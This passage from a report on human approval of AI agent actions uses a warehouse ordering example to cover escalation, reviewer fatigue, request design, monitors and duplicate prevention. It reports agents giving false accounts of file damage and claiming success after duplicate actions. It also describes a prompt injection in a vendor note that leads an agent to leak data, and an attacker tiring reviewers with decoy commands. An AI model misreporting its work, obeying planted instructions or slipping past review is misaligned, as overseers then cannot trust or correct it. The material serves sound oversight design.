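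The most doubtful assumption is that d is the same for every kind of mistake. A manager who sees only the 400-unit order and the uncorrected records has almost no chance of noticing the lost shipment. If d·L is less than c, a review isn't worth doing even when the proposal is certainly wrong, so the contents of the approval request matter as much as the decision to send it.

### Signals that a proposal may be wrong or costly

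The system has to estimate p and L from things it can measure. Six signals can help, and the last column of the table gives their likely values for the mistaken order:

| Signal | Calculation | Helps to estimate | Order of 400 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | Standard deviation of several value estimates | p | Low |
| Distance from training data | Distance of the state from typical training states | p | Ordinary |
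| Disagreement | Difference between the policy's action and the LLM agent's | p | 800 units |
| Value gap | Value of the best action minus the value of an alternative | L | Probably small |
| Size | Amount of money or goods | L | $8,000, below the limit |
| Irreversibility | Time left to undo the action, and the cost of doing so | L | Depends on the supplier |

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Suppose five value networks estimate the future profit from an order at $8,900, $9,000, $9,100, $9,200 and $9,300, a standard deviation of about $141. In an unfamiliar state they might give $6,000, $7,500, $9,000, $10,500 and $12,000, a standard deviation of about $2,121. The spread matters most when the networks also disagree about which order is best, since a network that values every order $3,000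 higher than the others would still choose the same order. All five networks can also make the same error. If they trained in a simulator where shipments always arrive, they will agree on ordering 400 units.

For the distance from training data, a program can measure how far each input is from its training average, in standard deviations. Suppose stock on hand averaged 500 units in training with a standard deviation of 150, and stock in transit averaged 800 with a standard deviation of 200:

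- With the uncorrected record (300, 800), the distance is √[(−200/150)² + 0²] ≈ 1.3.
- With the corrected record (300, 0), it is √[(−200/150)² + (−800/200)²] ≈ 4.2.

This signal would flag the correct record and pass the false one, because it detects only unusual inputs. (A more careful version, the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for inputs that tend to rise and fall together.)

Disagreement between the policy and the LLM agent is the only one of the six that responds to the supplier's email. Its size should be compared with the usual difference between the two, because an LLM may routinely differ from the policy, as the overstocking in the InventoryBench tests suggests. If the agent normally suggests 50 units more than the policy, with a standard deviation of 75, then a difference of 800 is (800 − 50) / 75 = 10 standard deviations above normal. The agent should choose its figure before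 it sees the policy's, which it might otherwise copy. Even an agent that isn't reliable enough to override the policy can be useful, because a mistaken disagreement leads only to an unnecessary review.

Size is the easiest signal to use. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling LLM agents, gives the example of a rule that escalates every purchase order of €50,000 or more. A program can read the amount from the order without estimating anything. However, an agent could stay below the limit by splitting a purchase into several orders, so the limit should apply to the total over a day or a week.

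L is lower when a mistake can be reversed, because someone may notice it while it is still cheap to correct. If the company would notice 80% of wrong orders in time to cancel them for $200 each, the expected loss from a wrong order falls from $6,000 to 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 6,000 = $1,360, and the break-even probability rises from 1.4% to 5.9%.

### Measuring how much a decision matters

Researchers who study the value gap call it *criticality*. In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a human trainer rated how much the choice of action mattered in each state, to help the agent learn. Later work has calculated criticality automatically. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the average reward an agent would lose by acting randomly for the next n steps instead of following its policy. In the video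 game Pong, a few random moves do no harm while the ball is far away, but they can lose the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

To estimate this loss, a program saves the current state and simulates what happens under the policy. It then returns to the saved state many times, takes n random actions each time before following the policy again, and compares the average reward with the reward from the first simulation. The simulations can stop early. If the effect on rewards is steady over time, stopping after h steps leaves out a share γ^h of the discounted total, so with γ = 0.99, 299 steps are enough to keep the error below 5%.

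This is usually too slow for live decisions, so the running system calculates a quick substitute. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) used the reward expected under the policy minus the reward expected after the worst single wrong step. A precomputed table, based on many simulations, converts this difference into a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent could take before the loss would probably exceed a chosen limit. The system calls a person when the margin is small.

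In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising that 5% of decisions could prevent about half of the losses. This is an upper limit, because a person would have to recognise the problem and know a better move. The margins shrink as a loss approaches, so some warnings may come too late for anyone to act on. Woods and colleagues describe examples from their tool but do not report a measured trial with people.

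A large gap between the best and worst actions means that a mistake would matter a lot, but it doesn't show that the agent is making one. Shi's traffic system, described above, instead uses the gap between the two best options and consults the LLM when their scores are nearly equal. When that gap is small, the optimiser's scores don't clearly favour either option, but if the scores are right, the choice also matters little.

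Any error in the simulator or value estimates carries over to both kinds of gap, so the warehouse policy's gap would show little harm from a small order. Random actions are also a rough substitute for real mistakes, which often repeat in the same direction, as when a policy subtracts the same lost shipment every week.

### Why a language model's stated confidence is weak evidence

An LLM agent can report that it is 95% confident in an order even if fewer than 95% of such orders are right. An agent's confidence may also be reasonable given what it has read, even if it hasn't received the supplier's email.

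*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how much a confidence threshold helps. A language model labelled 120 software tools by their effects, such as spending money or deleting files, so that a program could block the tools a user had forbidden. In simulations, 14% of the tools the program should have stopped got through. Sending the model's low-confidence labels to a person reduced this only to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 labels fell below the confidence threshold, so most of the mistakes were in labels the model was confident about.

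When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five of the tools received different action labels in different runs. Asking the same question several times may therefore reveal uncertainty that a single confidence score does not show, though a model can also make the same mistake every time.

A company can compare stated confidence with results. If 170 of 200 orders with a stated confidence of 95% turn out to be right, the true error rate is about 15%, not 5%. But the low break-even probability makes this a demanding test. To measure an error rate near 1.4% to within half a percentage point, the company would need about 2,100 orders with known outcomes:

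1.96² × 0.014 × 0.986 / 0.005² ≈ 2,100

It would have to repeat much of this work whenever it changed the model or the prompt. Until then, using stated confidence as one way to rank proposals is safer than using it as a value for p.

### A medical system that escalates confident decisions

A system that escalates only when its agents are unsure can miss the cases where an error would do the most harm. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system that also considers risk. It has no numerical optimiser. Its LLM agents are arranged in three tiers and play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent rates a case's risk from low to critical and reports a confidence score, its reasoning, and whether it recommends escalation.

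A case can go to the next tier if any agent in the current tier recommends escalation or the tier agrees on it. Agents in the next tier may accept the case or send it back with feedback. They accepted 85.0% of escalations from the first tier to the second and 70.1% from the second to the third. After the last agent has handled the case, the system decides whether to request human oversight.

The system requested a person more often when the final agent's confidence was high. It had rated most cases with confidence above about 0.90 as high or critical risk. This pattern, which Kim and colleagues call counterintuitive, makes sense because the score measures confidence in the risk assessment. An agent that is 95% sure a patient is in danger has a strong reason to call a doctor. A rule that escalated only low-confidence answers would have kept many of these cases from reaching a doctor.

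In the escalation rule, a critical case has a large L, which can justify a review even when p is small. But the risk level is still a language model's judgment. When the team instructed some agents to underrate risk and resist escalation, safety scores fell, although by less than in two other multi-agent systems.

The team also tested feedback from doctors on 20 triage cases. It raised the system's correct answers from 8 to 12 without making any correct answer wrong. Six doctors working alone averaged 51.8%. The gain of four cases is encouraging but too small to show how much doctors would add in general, and it doesn't show that the system would have sent them the right cases.

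### How long a proposal waits

The escalation rule considers one proposal at a time, as if a reviewer were always free. Besanson instead models escalations as a queue. If N reviewers each handle μ cases an hour and λ cases arrive each hour, the average wait before a review begins is:

wait = P / (Nμ − λ)

The Erlang-C formula gives P, the probability that a new case has to wait. For two reviewers, it simplifies to P = 2ρ² / (1 + ρ), where ρ = λ / 2μ is the share of their time spent on reviews.

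Suppose two reviewers handle 12 cases an hour each and receive 20 an hour between them. Then ρ = 20/24 ≈ 0.833 and P ≈ 0.758, so the wait is 0.758 / (24 − 20) ≈ 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes. The wait rises steeply as the reviewers approach their limit of 24:

| Cases per hour | Average wait | Share waiting more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute | 2% |
| 15 | 3 minutes | 11% |
| 20 | 11 minutes | 39% |
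| 23 | 56 minutes | 79% |
| 25 | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

At 25 cases an hour, the backlog grows by about one case every hour. At 20 an hour, a third reviewer would cut the average wait to about one minute. Raising the escalation threshold until only 15 cases arrive an hour would cut it to three minutes, but the five least worrying proposals each hour would then go through without review. When reviewers are short of time, the system should prioritize the cases with the largest expected benefit per minute of review, even if others also exceed the break-even probability.

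The formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently. But exceptions tend to arrive together, because one port strike can affect dozens of orders in a morning. Waits will therefore probably be longest when the decisions matter most.

### Comparing the wait with the time left to act

Whether an average wait of 11 minutes is acceptable depends on when the action takes effect. If the warehouse places an order immediately and reviews it afterwards, the review has to finish while the order can still be undone. Suppose the supplier allows free cancellation for 30 minutes and a review takes about five. The review then has to start within 25 minutes. At 20 cases an hour, about 14% would wait longer than that, even though the average wait is well within the cancellation period.

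If an approval gate holds the order instead, nothing has to be undone, but the proposal can stop being useful while it waits. A price quotation may expire, or the warehouse may sell more stock and need a different order.

In Besanson's purchasing example, the gate holds a large order for up to 10 minutes and rejects it if nobody answers. With two reviewers and 20 cases an hour, the average wait alone would exceed 10 minutes. He recommends adding reviewers, blocking that kind of action outright, or tightening the escalation rule. However, he notes that a tighter rule sends more cases to the queue. It helps only if it sends them early enough to make up for the longer wait.

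### When rejecting by default does harm

Besanson requires *default denial*, meaning that a proposal without a timely answer counts as rejected. He argues that executing unanswered proposals would remove the protection exactly when reviewers are overloaded. This is a sensible default for payments, deletions and other actions that can usually wait.

Automatically rejecting a proposal when no one answers can be harmful if doing nothing is dangerous. If an operator doesn't answer a proposal to relieve an overloaded power line, rejecting it leaves the line overloaded. An insulin pump that stops whenever a request expires could harm a patient whose glucose is rising. In these cases the system needs a fallback action that someone has approved in advance, such as a small correction within known safe limits.

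In the lost-shipment example, splitting the order is a better fallback than accepting or rejecting all of it. The warehouse needs at least 400 units whether or not the missing 800 arrive, so it can order those 400 immediately for $8,000, which is within the spending limit, and hold the other 800 for the manager's decision. Rejecting all 1,200 would delay the 400 that nobody disputes. Splitting the order may add a delivery charge, and it is acceptable here only because the larger part still goes to the manager.

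### When more reviews make a system less safe

With a break-even probability of 1.4%, a cautious company might send almost everything to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar result for 125 commands that a coding agent might run, deliberately weighted towards ones that are hard to judge. The penalty was 50 points for automatically allowing a catastrophic command and 1 point for stopping a safe one, so a command was worth escalating if it had more than about a 2% chance of being catastrophic. An LLM gave each command a risk score from 0 to 100, but the scores separated safe and dangerous commands so poorly that escalating nearly all of them gave the lowest penalty.

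This calculation assumes that the reviewer never tires. Turan then simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous command up to a capacity C and becomes less reliable after that:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))

With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches 60% of dangerous commands by the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Escalating a harmless command now has a hidden cost, because it makes the reviewer less reliable for the dangerous ones that follow. Safety was highest when the system escalated some commands and allowed the rest:

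| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous commands missed at that rate | Missed when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No person took part. Turan chose the shape of the decline and acknowledges that the result follows from it, so the percentages don't show how much a real company should escalate. The result also concerns the load on one reviewer, not the total amount of review. In the same model, three reviewers with a capacity of 50 each could share all 125 commands and catch every dangerous one, since none would see more than 42.

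The model still includes reviewer fatigue, which the simple escalation rule leaves out. If fatigue lowers the warehouse manager's detection rate from 60% to 30%, the break-even probability rises from 1.4% to 2.7%. An attacker could also cause this fatigue on purpose. In another simulation, with a capacity of 25, the attacker hid one malicious command behind 50 harmless ones. The reviewer approved the malicious command 40% of the time when the system escalated 88% of routine commands, and never when the system escalated 26%.

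### Whether people can settle decisions in advance

Setting standing rules for some cases in advance could reduce the number of approval requests. Yan tested this in an online trial with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

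One group approved or rejected every action. For another group, a language model decided which actions needed approval, and it sent all seven unrequested actions to the participant. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Asked every time | Model chose when to ask | Standing rules |
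|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than asking every time (95% range 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference between standing rules and the model-based system was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of requests, but it was unclear whether they saved time overall once the time spent writing them was included.

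The rules were weak mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left most decisions open. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without blocking any useful ones, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". This was understandable, because they didn't know in advance which actions the rule would cover.

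It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so much. They saw fewer requests than those asked every time, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation, although 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. They may have felt that an "ask" rule already protected them enough, but the trial did not test this. The two groups' approval rates are also not fully comparable, because people with standing rules saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them.

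Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the original random assignment. The extra recruits did not create the result, because the gap between standing rules and asking every time was 25.0 points in the original sample, though that sample had only 16 people in the standing-rules group. The participants had no real money or data at stake, and a purchasing manager who knows the suppliers might write firmer rules.

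The four categories may also have been too broad. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient but still asking about new ones. A warehouse could automatically allow a replacement order of up to 900 units from an existing supplier when the carrier has confirmed the loss, and reject any request to pay a new bank account until someone has verified it. Both rules fix the outcome in advance, while "ask about large purchases" leaves it to a person each time.

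## Preparing the approval request and carrying out the answer

A prompt that asks the manager to approve "1,200 units for $24,000" would satisfy the company's spending rule. But it doesn't mention the lost shipment or the policy's order of 400, so the manager could judge only whether 1,200 sounds like a normal quantity. To judge the order properly, the manager needs:

- the exact action, with every value that the program will send to the supplier
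- the current state, with the time of each reading
- the predicted consequences, including how easily the company could reverse the action
- the policy's original proposal and any change the LLM agent made to it
- the alternatives, including doing nothing
- any doubts that remain
- the deadline for an answer
- the fallback action if nobody answers in time

Software practitioners have similar needs. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from AI agents. They concluded that the requests should explain more clearly what an action's consequences are and whether it can be undone.

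### Why the facts should come from records

A program should copy the quantities, prices and forecasts into the request directly from the order system, the databases and the policy's output. If the LLM agent supplied them instead, one misreading could corrupt both the order and the facts the manager uses to check it. The agent can add a summary, but the request should label it as commentary.

An agent's account of its own actions can be badly wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, gave a false account in 11%, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. People mostly report striking failures, so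 these figures don't show how agents usually behave.

The user's review, or lack of one, contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, showing a command instead of its effect (some reports fall into both groups). For example, approving "python3 setup.py" looks routine but allows any code in that file to run. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, which is plausible, though a collection of reports can't establish it.

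Their remedy is a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user has seen them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed provisional, so the user could still reject them. A warehouse can do something similar with a draft order, which shows the manager exactly what the supplier will receive. A live power line can't be switched provisionally, so a request to switch one has to rely on a simulation.

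### The request for the lost shipment

In this invented request, the carrier's tracking data supports the supplier's email, and a program has therefore corrected the stock record:

| Part | What the manager sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Buy 1,200 units at $20 each from the usual supplier, $24,000 in total | Draft order |
| State | 300 units on hand at 09:30. In transit: 800 until 09:25, then 0 | Stock database |
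| Policy's proposal | 400 units with 800 in transit, 1,200 with none | Policy, run at 09:00 and 09:30 |
| LLM agent's change | From 400 to 1,200 | Record of the agent's actions |
| Evidence of the loss | Supplier's email at 08:05. No movement of the shipment for six days, checked at 09:20 | Email archive and carrier |
| Doubts | Nobody has phoned the supplier. In 10 of 865 past cases with the same evidence, the shipment arrived | Call log and past orders |
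| Reversal | Free cancellation for 30 minutes after ordering | Supplier contract |
| Deadline | 14:30 | Supplier's ordering hours |
| If nobody answers | Buy 400 units for $8,000 and send a new request for the other 800 | Fallback approved in advance |
| Commentary | "The first calculation relied on 800 units that are now lost." | LLM agent |

The request then compares the options, ignoring sales in the meantime:

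| | Buy nothing | 400 units (policy's first proposal) | 900 units | 1,200 units (agent's change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0 | $8,000 | $18,000 | $24,000 |
| Stock if the shipment is lost | 300 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Stock if it arrives | 1,100 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,300 |

As before, 900 units is the largest order that fits in the hall either way. Another 300 units would earn 300 × $7.50 = $2,250 if the shipment is lost, but would overfill the hall if it arrives. Since the shipment was lost in 855 of the 865 past cases, the larger order is better unless an overfull hall would cost more than about $190,000:

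855 × $2,250 / 10 ≈ $192,000

The manager may know something that changes this calculation, such as a second hall with free space.

### A test of four request designs

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the contents of a request matter. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each person one of four designs. Each participant made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, but no numerical policy.

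In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can detect the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

| Design | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
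|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The tool's exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The user's instructions and every earlier step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | The same facts as the log, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

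The reviewer read in the consequence statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement included links to the steps that supported this, but no judgment on whether the action broke the rules.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising the same information better is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence statement than with the log, but the 95% range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. With each design, people approved 7 of 30 requests whose violations depended on a chain of steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for these cases and a diagram of the steps might work better.

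The extra rejections of legitimate requests could matter more in practice than in the study, because real violations are rarer. If 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, then at the study's rates, switching from the conventional prompt to the consequence statement would prevent about 3 unsafe approvals and cause about 58 more mistaken rejections. At the earlier warehouse costs of $6,000 for a wrong order and $500 for a mistaken rejection, switching would lose the company about $10,000. This estimate is rough because it relies on a difference of only 7 legitimate requests in 120, and because people may behave differently when violations are rare. Even so, a company should measure both kinds of error before it adopts a new design.

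All the consequence statements in the study were correct. An incorrect one could mislead reviewers, and Hossain and colleagues call for testing whether people would notice the error.

### Pausing the program and receiving the answer

Asking for approval during a task is already common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found the feature in 15 of 21 agent systems in use. After preparing the request, the program should:

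1. Save the request and the state it depends on.
2. Stop, without placing the order.
3. Receive an answer, which may be to approve, edit or reject.
4. Confirm that the person who answered has the authority to do so.
5. Check that the situation hasn't changed in a way that matters.
6. Run the constraint filter on the final action, including any edit.
7. Execute the action once.
8. Log what happened.

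LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause a program until a person responds. According to its developer, LangChain, the framework saves the program's state, waits indefinitely for an answer, and then uses a stored identifier to load the right state. The program restarts the current step from the beginning, rather than continuing from the line where it stopped. If that step had emailed the supplier before the pause, it would send the email again. Anything that affects the outside world should therefore come after the pause or be *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

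In LangChain, a developer can write a condition that decides which actions need approval, and the framework checks this condition again when the program resumes. LangChain's guide *human in the loop* warns that if the condition no longer applies, the action goes ahead even if the reviewer rejected it. Suppose the condition reads the company's current spending limit, and the company raises that limit from $10,000 to $25,000 while the warehouse order is waiting. The $24,000 order would then go out despite the manager's rejection. To prevent this, the program should save the condition's original result with the request.

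LangChain warns that a large edit may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run a tool several times. It is safer to treat the edited order as a new proposal and check it again. An order cut from 1,200 units to 1,000 still fits in the hall, but raising it to 1,300 brings the cost to $26,000, which could exceed the manager's own authority.

The program should identify the manager through the company's login system. An approval example in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* records a name and a time, but the calling program supplies the name, so the record alone doesn't prove who approved. The answer must also apply to the order the manager saw. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* documentation describes a check that a resumed action matches the original request and has unchanged inputs, which prevents a forged answer from altering the order.

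When rejecting a request, the manager should state how much the rejection covers. The manager may think 1,200 units is too many, or may know that the shipment isn't lost. In the second case, the agent shouldn't propose ordering 1,100 units based on the same mistake. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate options for rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may approve out of fatigue.

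### Answers that arrive too late

A system that waits indefinitely needs a separate deadline. In Cloudflare's examples, the system sends a reminder after 4 hours, escalates after 24 hours and stops waiting after 7 days. These times might suit an expense claim, but the warehouse has to order the same day.

When the deadline passes, the program must close the request before it carries out the fallback. Suppose it buys 400 units at 14:30 and the manager approves the original 1,200 at 14:45. If the program accepts the late approval, the warehouse will have 300 + 400 + 1,200 = 1,900 units, which is 400 above its target. The program should refuse the late answer and direct the manager to the new request for 800 units.

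An approval can also be out of date even if it arrives before the deadline. If the carrier finds the shipment at 11:30 and the manager approves at 14:00 without knowing this, the order would bring the stock to 2,300 units. LangChain advises developers to read prices, stock levels and company rules again after a long pause.

The program also needs a rule for which changes matter, since stock levels change all day. It could run the policy again and compare the result with the approved order. If the warehouse has sold 20 units since the morning, the policy now orders 1,500 − 280 − 0 = 1,220 units. With a tolerance of 5%, the program would still buy the 1,200 units that the manager approved. If the shipment has arrived, the policy orders 400, and the program should cancel the approval and prepare a new request. The program should run this check immediately before placing the order, because the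 situation can also change between the check and the order.

### Executing the order only once

One approval can lead to several orders if the program receives it more than once, for example because the manager double-clicks or a web server repeats a message. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested this by having several processes answer the same LangGraph approval at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action every time, and in the other four, at least 93% did. When the repeated answers arrived one after another, the action ran only once.

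Khan also resumed the same saved pause twice, first with an approval and then with a rejection. LangGraph ignored the rejection and returned the result of the approval again. A manager who had changed their mind might think they had stopped the order.

Khan's remedy for simultaneous answers is a *consume-once* rule, in which a shared database marks the approval as used before any action starts and refuses all other attempts to use it. In each test, exactly one process went ahead. Khan has not yet released the test code. The tests used version 1.2.9, and LangChain's documentation already refers to a newer version, so the current behaviour may differ.

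A program can place two orders even if it uses an approval only once. Suppose it sends the order at 14:00 and gets no reply. The supplier may not have received the order, may have accepted it but sent a reply that was lost, or may still be processing it. If the program checks at 14:02, finds no order and sends another, the original may still go through at 14:05. The warehouse would then receive 2,400 units for $48,000.

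*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often LLM agents duplicate an action by retrying it, using 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing and email. The six strongest models almost always checked whether the action had happened before retrying. They duplicated it in 0.5% of runs when the first request had gone through and only the reply was missing. When the first request was still being processed, they duplicated it in 56% of runs because the check found nothing.

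Better checking can't solve this problem. While the first request is still being processed, the agent sees what it would see if the request had never arrived, so any agent that eventually retries a lost request will also retry one that is still being processed. Waiting works only if the delay has a known limit. In a test with delays between 40 seconds and 2 hours, waiting an hour before checking resulted in exactly one action in 84% of runs.

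An *idempotency key* is a better solution. The program creates a unique label for the approved order and sends the label with every attempt. The supplier's system carries out only one order with that label and answers any repeat with the original result. When every simulated service that needed keys accepted them, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of retries did when an agent had sent the first attempt without a key. The ordinary program that places the order, not the LLM agent, should therefore attach the key.

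If the supplier's system doesn't accept keys, the program should ask a person before it tries again. Li found that the strongest models caused fewer duplicates when they couldn't check an action (13%) than when they could (about 30%). They usually asked a human operator when they couldn't check, but checking often gave them false reassurance.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

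An approval gate that considers one action at a time can also miss a problem spread over several steps. For example, a warehouse agent allowed to read price lists, create spreadsheets and email suppliers could combine these actions to send one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that existing rule-checking programs can't prevent this because they judge each request independently. Rules have to take account of earlier steps, for instance by blocking external emails after the agent has read confidential data.

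The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built follows the data more closely. Whenever an agent creates a file, the monitor records the sources of everything the agent used to make it:

sources of the new file = sources of input 1 ∪ sources of input 2 ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means that the new file inherits every source on either list. If the agent combines a price list with a delivery schedule, the resulting spreadsheet inherits the sources of both, even if its name mentions only deliveries. Before the agent sends a file, the monitor compares the file's history with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

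The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the team removed its memory of those steps. The team then set the monitor to block violations and unknown cases automatically in a test with two small language models. Harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

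The results depended on a complete record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking unknown cases reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a reviewer and stating which evidence is missing.

### What to log

For the warehouse order, the log should contain the policy's proposal, the agent's change, the request exactly as the manager saw it, the answer, the results of the final checks, and the idempotency key. Without the saved request, an investigator could not tell what the manager knew, because the figures in the stock database will soon change.

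The log should also be *tamper-evident*, as Tallam recommends, so that an investigator can detect later changes. One common method is to store in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the code calculated from it will no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

The log should take the outcome from the supplier's system, not from the agent's final message. Li's agents reported completing the task in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated an action. If the supplier hasn't confirmed the order, the log should record its status as unknown, and someone should find out what happened before the policy counts those 1,200 units as in transit.

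## What reviewers add and what they miss

An approval gate makes sure a manager sees the order for 1,200 units, but the manager may still miss a mistake or replace a good order with a worse one. In the second half of the InventoryBench study, which is the closest test of a system like the warehouse's, people earned more by changing the LLM's orders. Most other experiments give less reason to trust reviewers.

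### The classroom experiment

Baek and colleagues turned three of their H&M ordering problems into an online game and ran it in a classroom with 69 participants. Participation was voluntary and did not affect grades, and the team preregistered its hypotheses. Participants were meant to manage all three products, each in a different, randomly assigned mode, but some ran out of time, which left 187 results instead of 207.

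The modes differed in who chose the quantity. In one, participants saw the ordering rule's recommendation and decided for themselves. In another, they also saw the LLM's revised recommendation and its reasons before deciding. In the last, the LLM placed the orders, and participants could only type advice every four periods. For comparison, the team ran the rule without people, and the LLM 100 times per product. The scores use the same scale as the earlier tests:

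| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordering rule alone | 0.376 |
| Rule proposes, LLM decides | 0.482 |
| Rule proposes, participant decides | 0.466 |
| Rule proposes, LLM revises, participant decides | 0.534 |
| Rule proposes, LLM decides with participant's guidance | 0.464 |

Participants who saw the LLM's recommendation scored 0.068 higher than those who saw only the rule's, after adjustment for differences among participants and among products. They also scored significantly higher than the LLM alone.

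The people and the LLM seem to have corrected some of the same mistakes. People alone added 0.090 to the rule's score and the LLM alone added 0.106. Together they added 0.158, but they might have added 0.196 if they had corrected entirely different mistakes.

Guidance every four periods did not help. The LLM scored 0.464 with guidance and 0.482 without it, a difference about as large as the margin of error. Participants' judgment was apparently more useful when they applied it to a specific order than when the LLM had to interpret it. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could change this result.

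### When participants changed the LLM's order

To see when participants disagreed with the LLM, the team compared its recommendation with the participant's final order in each period. The clearest disagreement was over a pair of trousers for which a quarter of all orders never arrived. The ordering rule can't detect lost orders, and the LLM sometimes followed the rule instead of writing those orders off. In later periods, participants consistently ordered more than the LLM recommended. One participant who was giving guidance correctly identified the warehouse's problem, writing that the "in-transit inventory is inaccurate".

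For a blazer, participants ordered less than the LLM recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. Across products, they tended to depart from its recommendations just after a jump in demand.

Baek and colleagues conclude that people and LLMs improve on the rule through the same kind of reasoning and help each other because they don't always make the same mistakes. That fits the overlap in the scores. But the evidence about individual changes is indirect, since it comes from average differences and written advice, not the profit from each change. The trousers are a convincing case because the orders really were lost. A reaction to a jump in demand could just as easily be a mistake, like the LLM's tendency to treat one busy week as a trend.

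Baek and colleagues also mention earlier research on forecasts at four supply-chain companies, in which large adjustments by staff tended to improve accuracy and small ones to reduce it. A plausible reason is that people make large changes when they know something specific. If so, a manager who cuts 1,200 units to 1,150 because the number feels high is less likely to help than one who cuts it to 400 after finding the shipment.

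### Two kinds of complementarity

*Complementarity* means that a person with AI does better than the better of the two alone. For a whole population, the comparison uses averages:

population gain = average score with AI − the larger of (average score without AI, AI's score)

In the experiment, this was 0.534 − 0.484 = 0.050, or about 10%. (The 0.484 is slightly higher than the LLM's 0.482 in the table, apparently because the team chose the better average separately for each product.)

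The individual version makes the same comparison for one person:

individual gain = person's score with AI − the larger of (that person's score without AI, AI's score)

A population can gain even if no individual does. In this invented example, the weaker manager always copies the AI and the stronger one always ignores it:

| | Without AI | AI alone | With AI | Individual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
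| Weaker manager | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Stronger manager | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |

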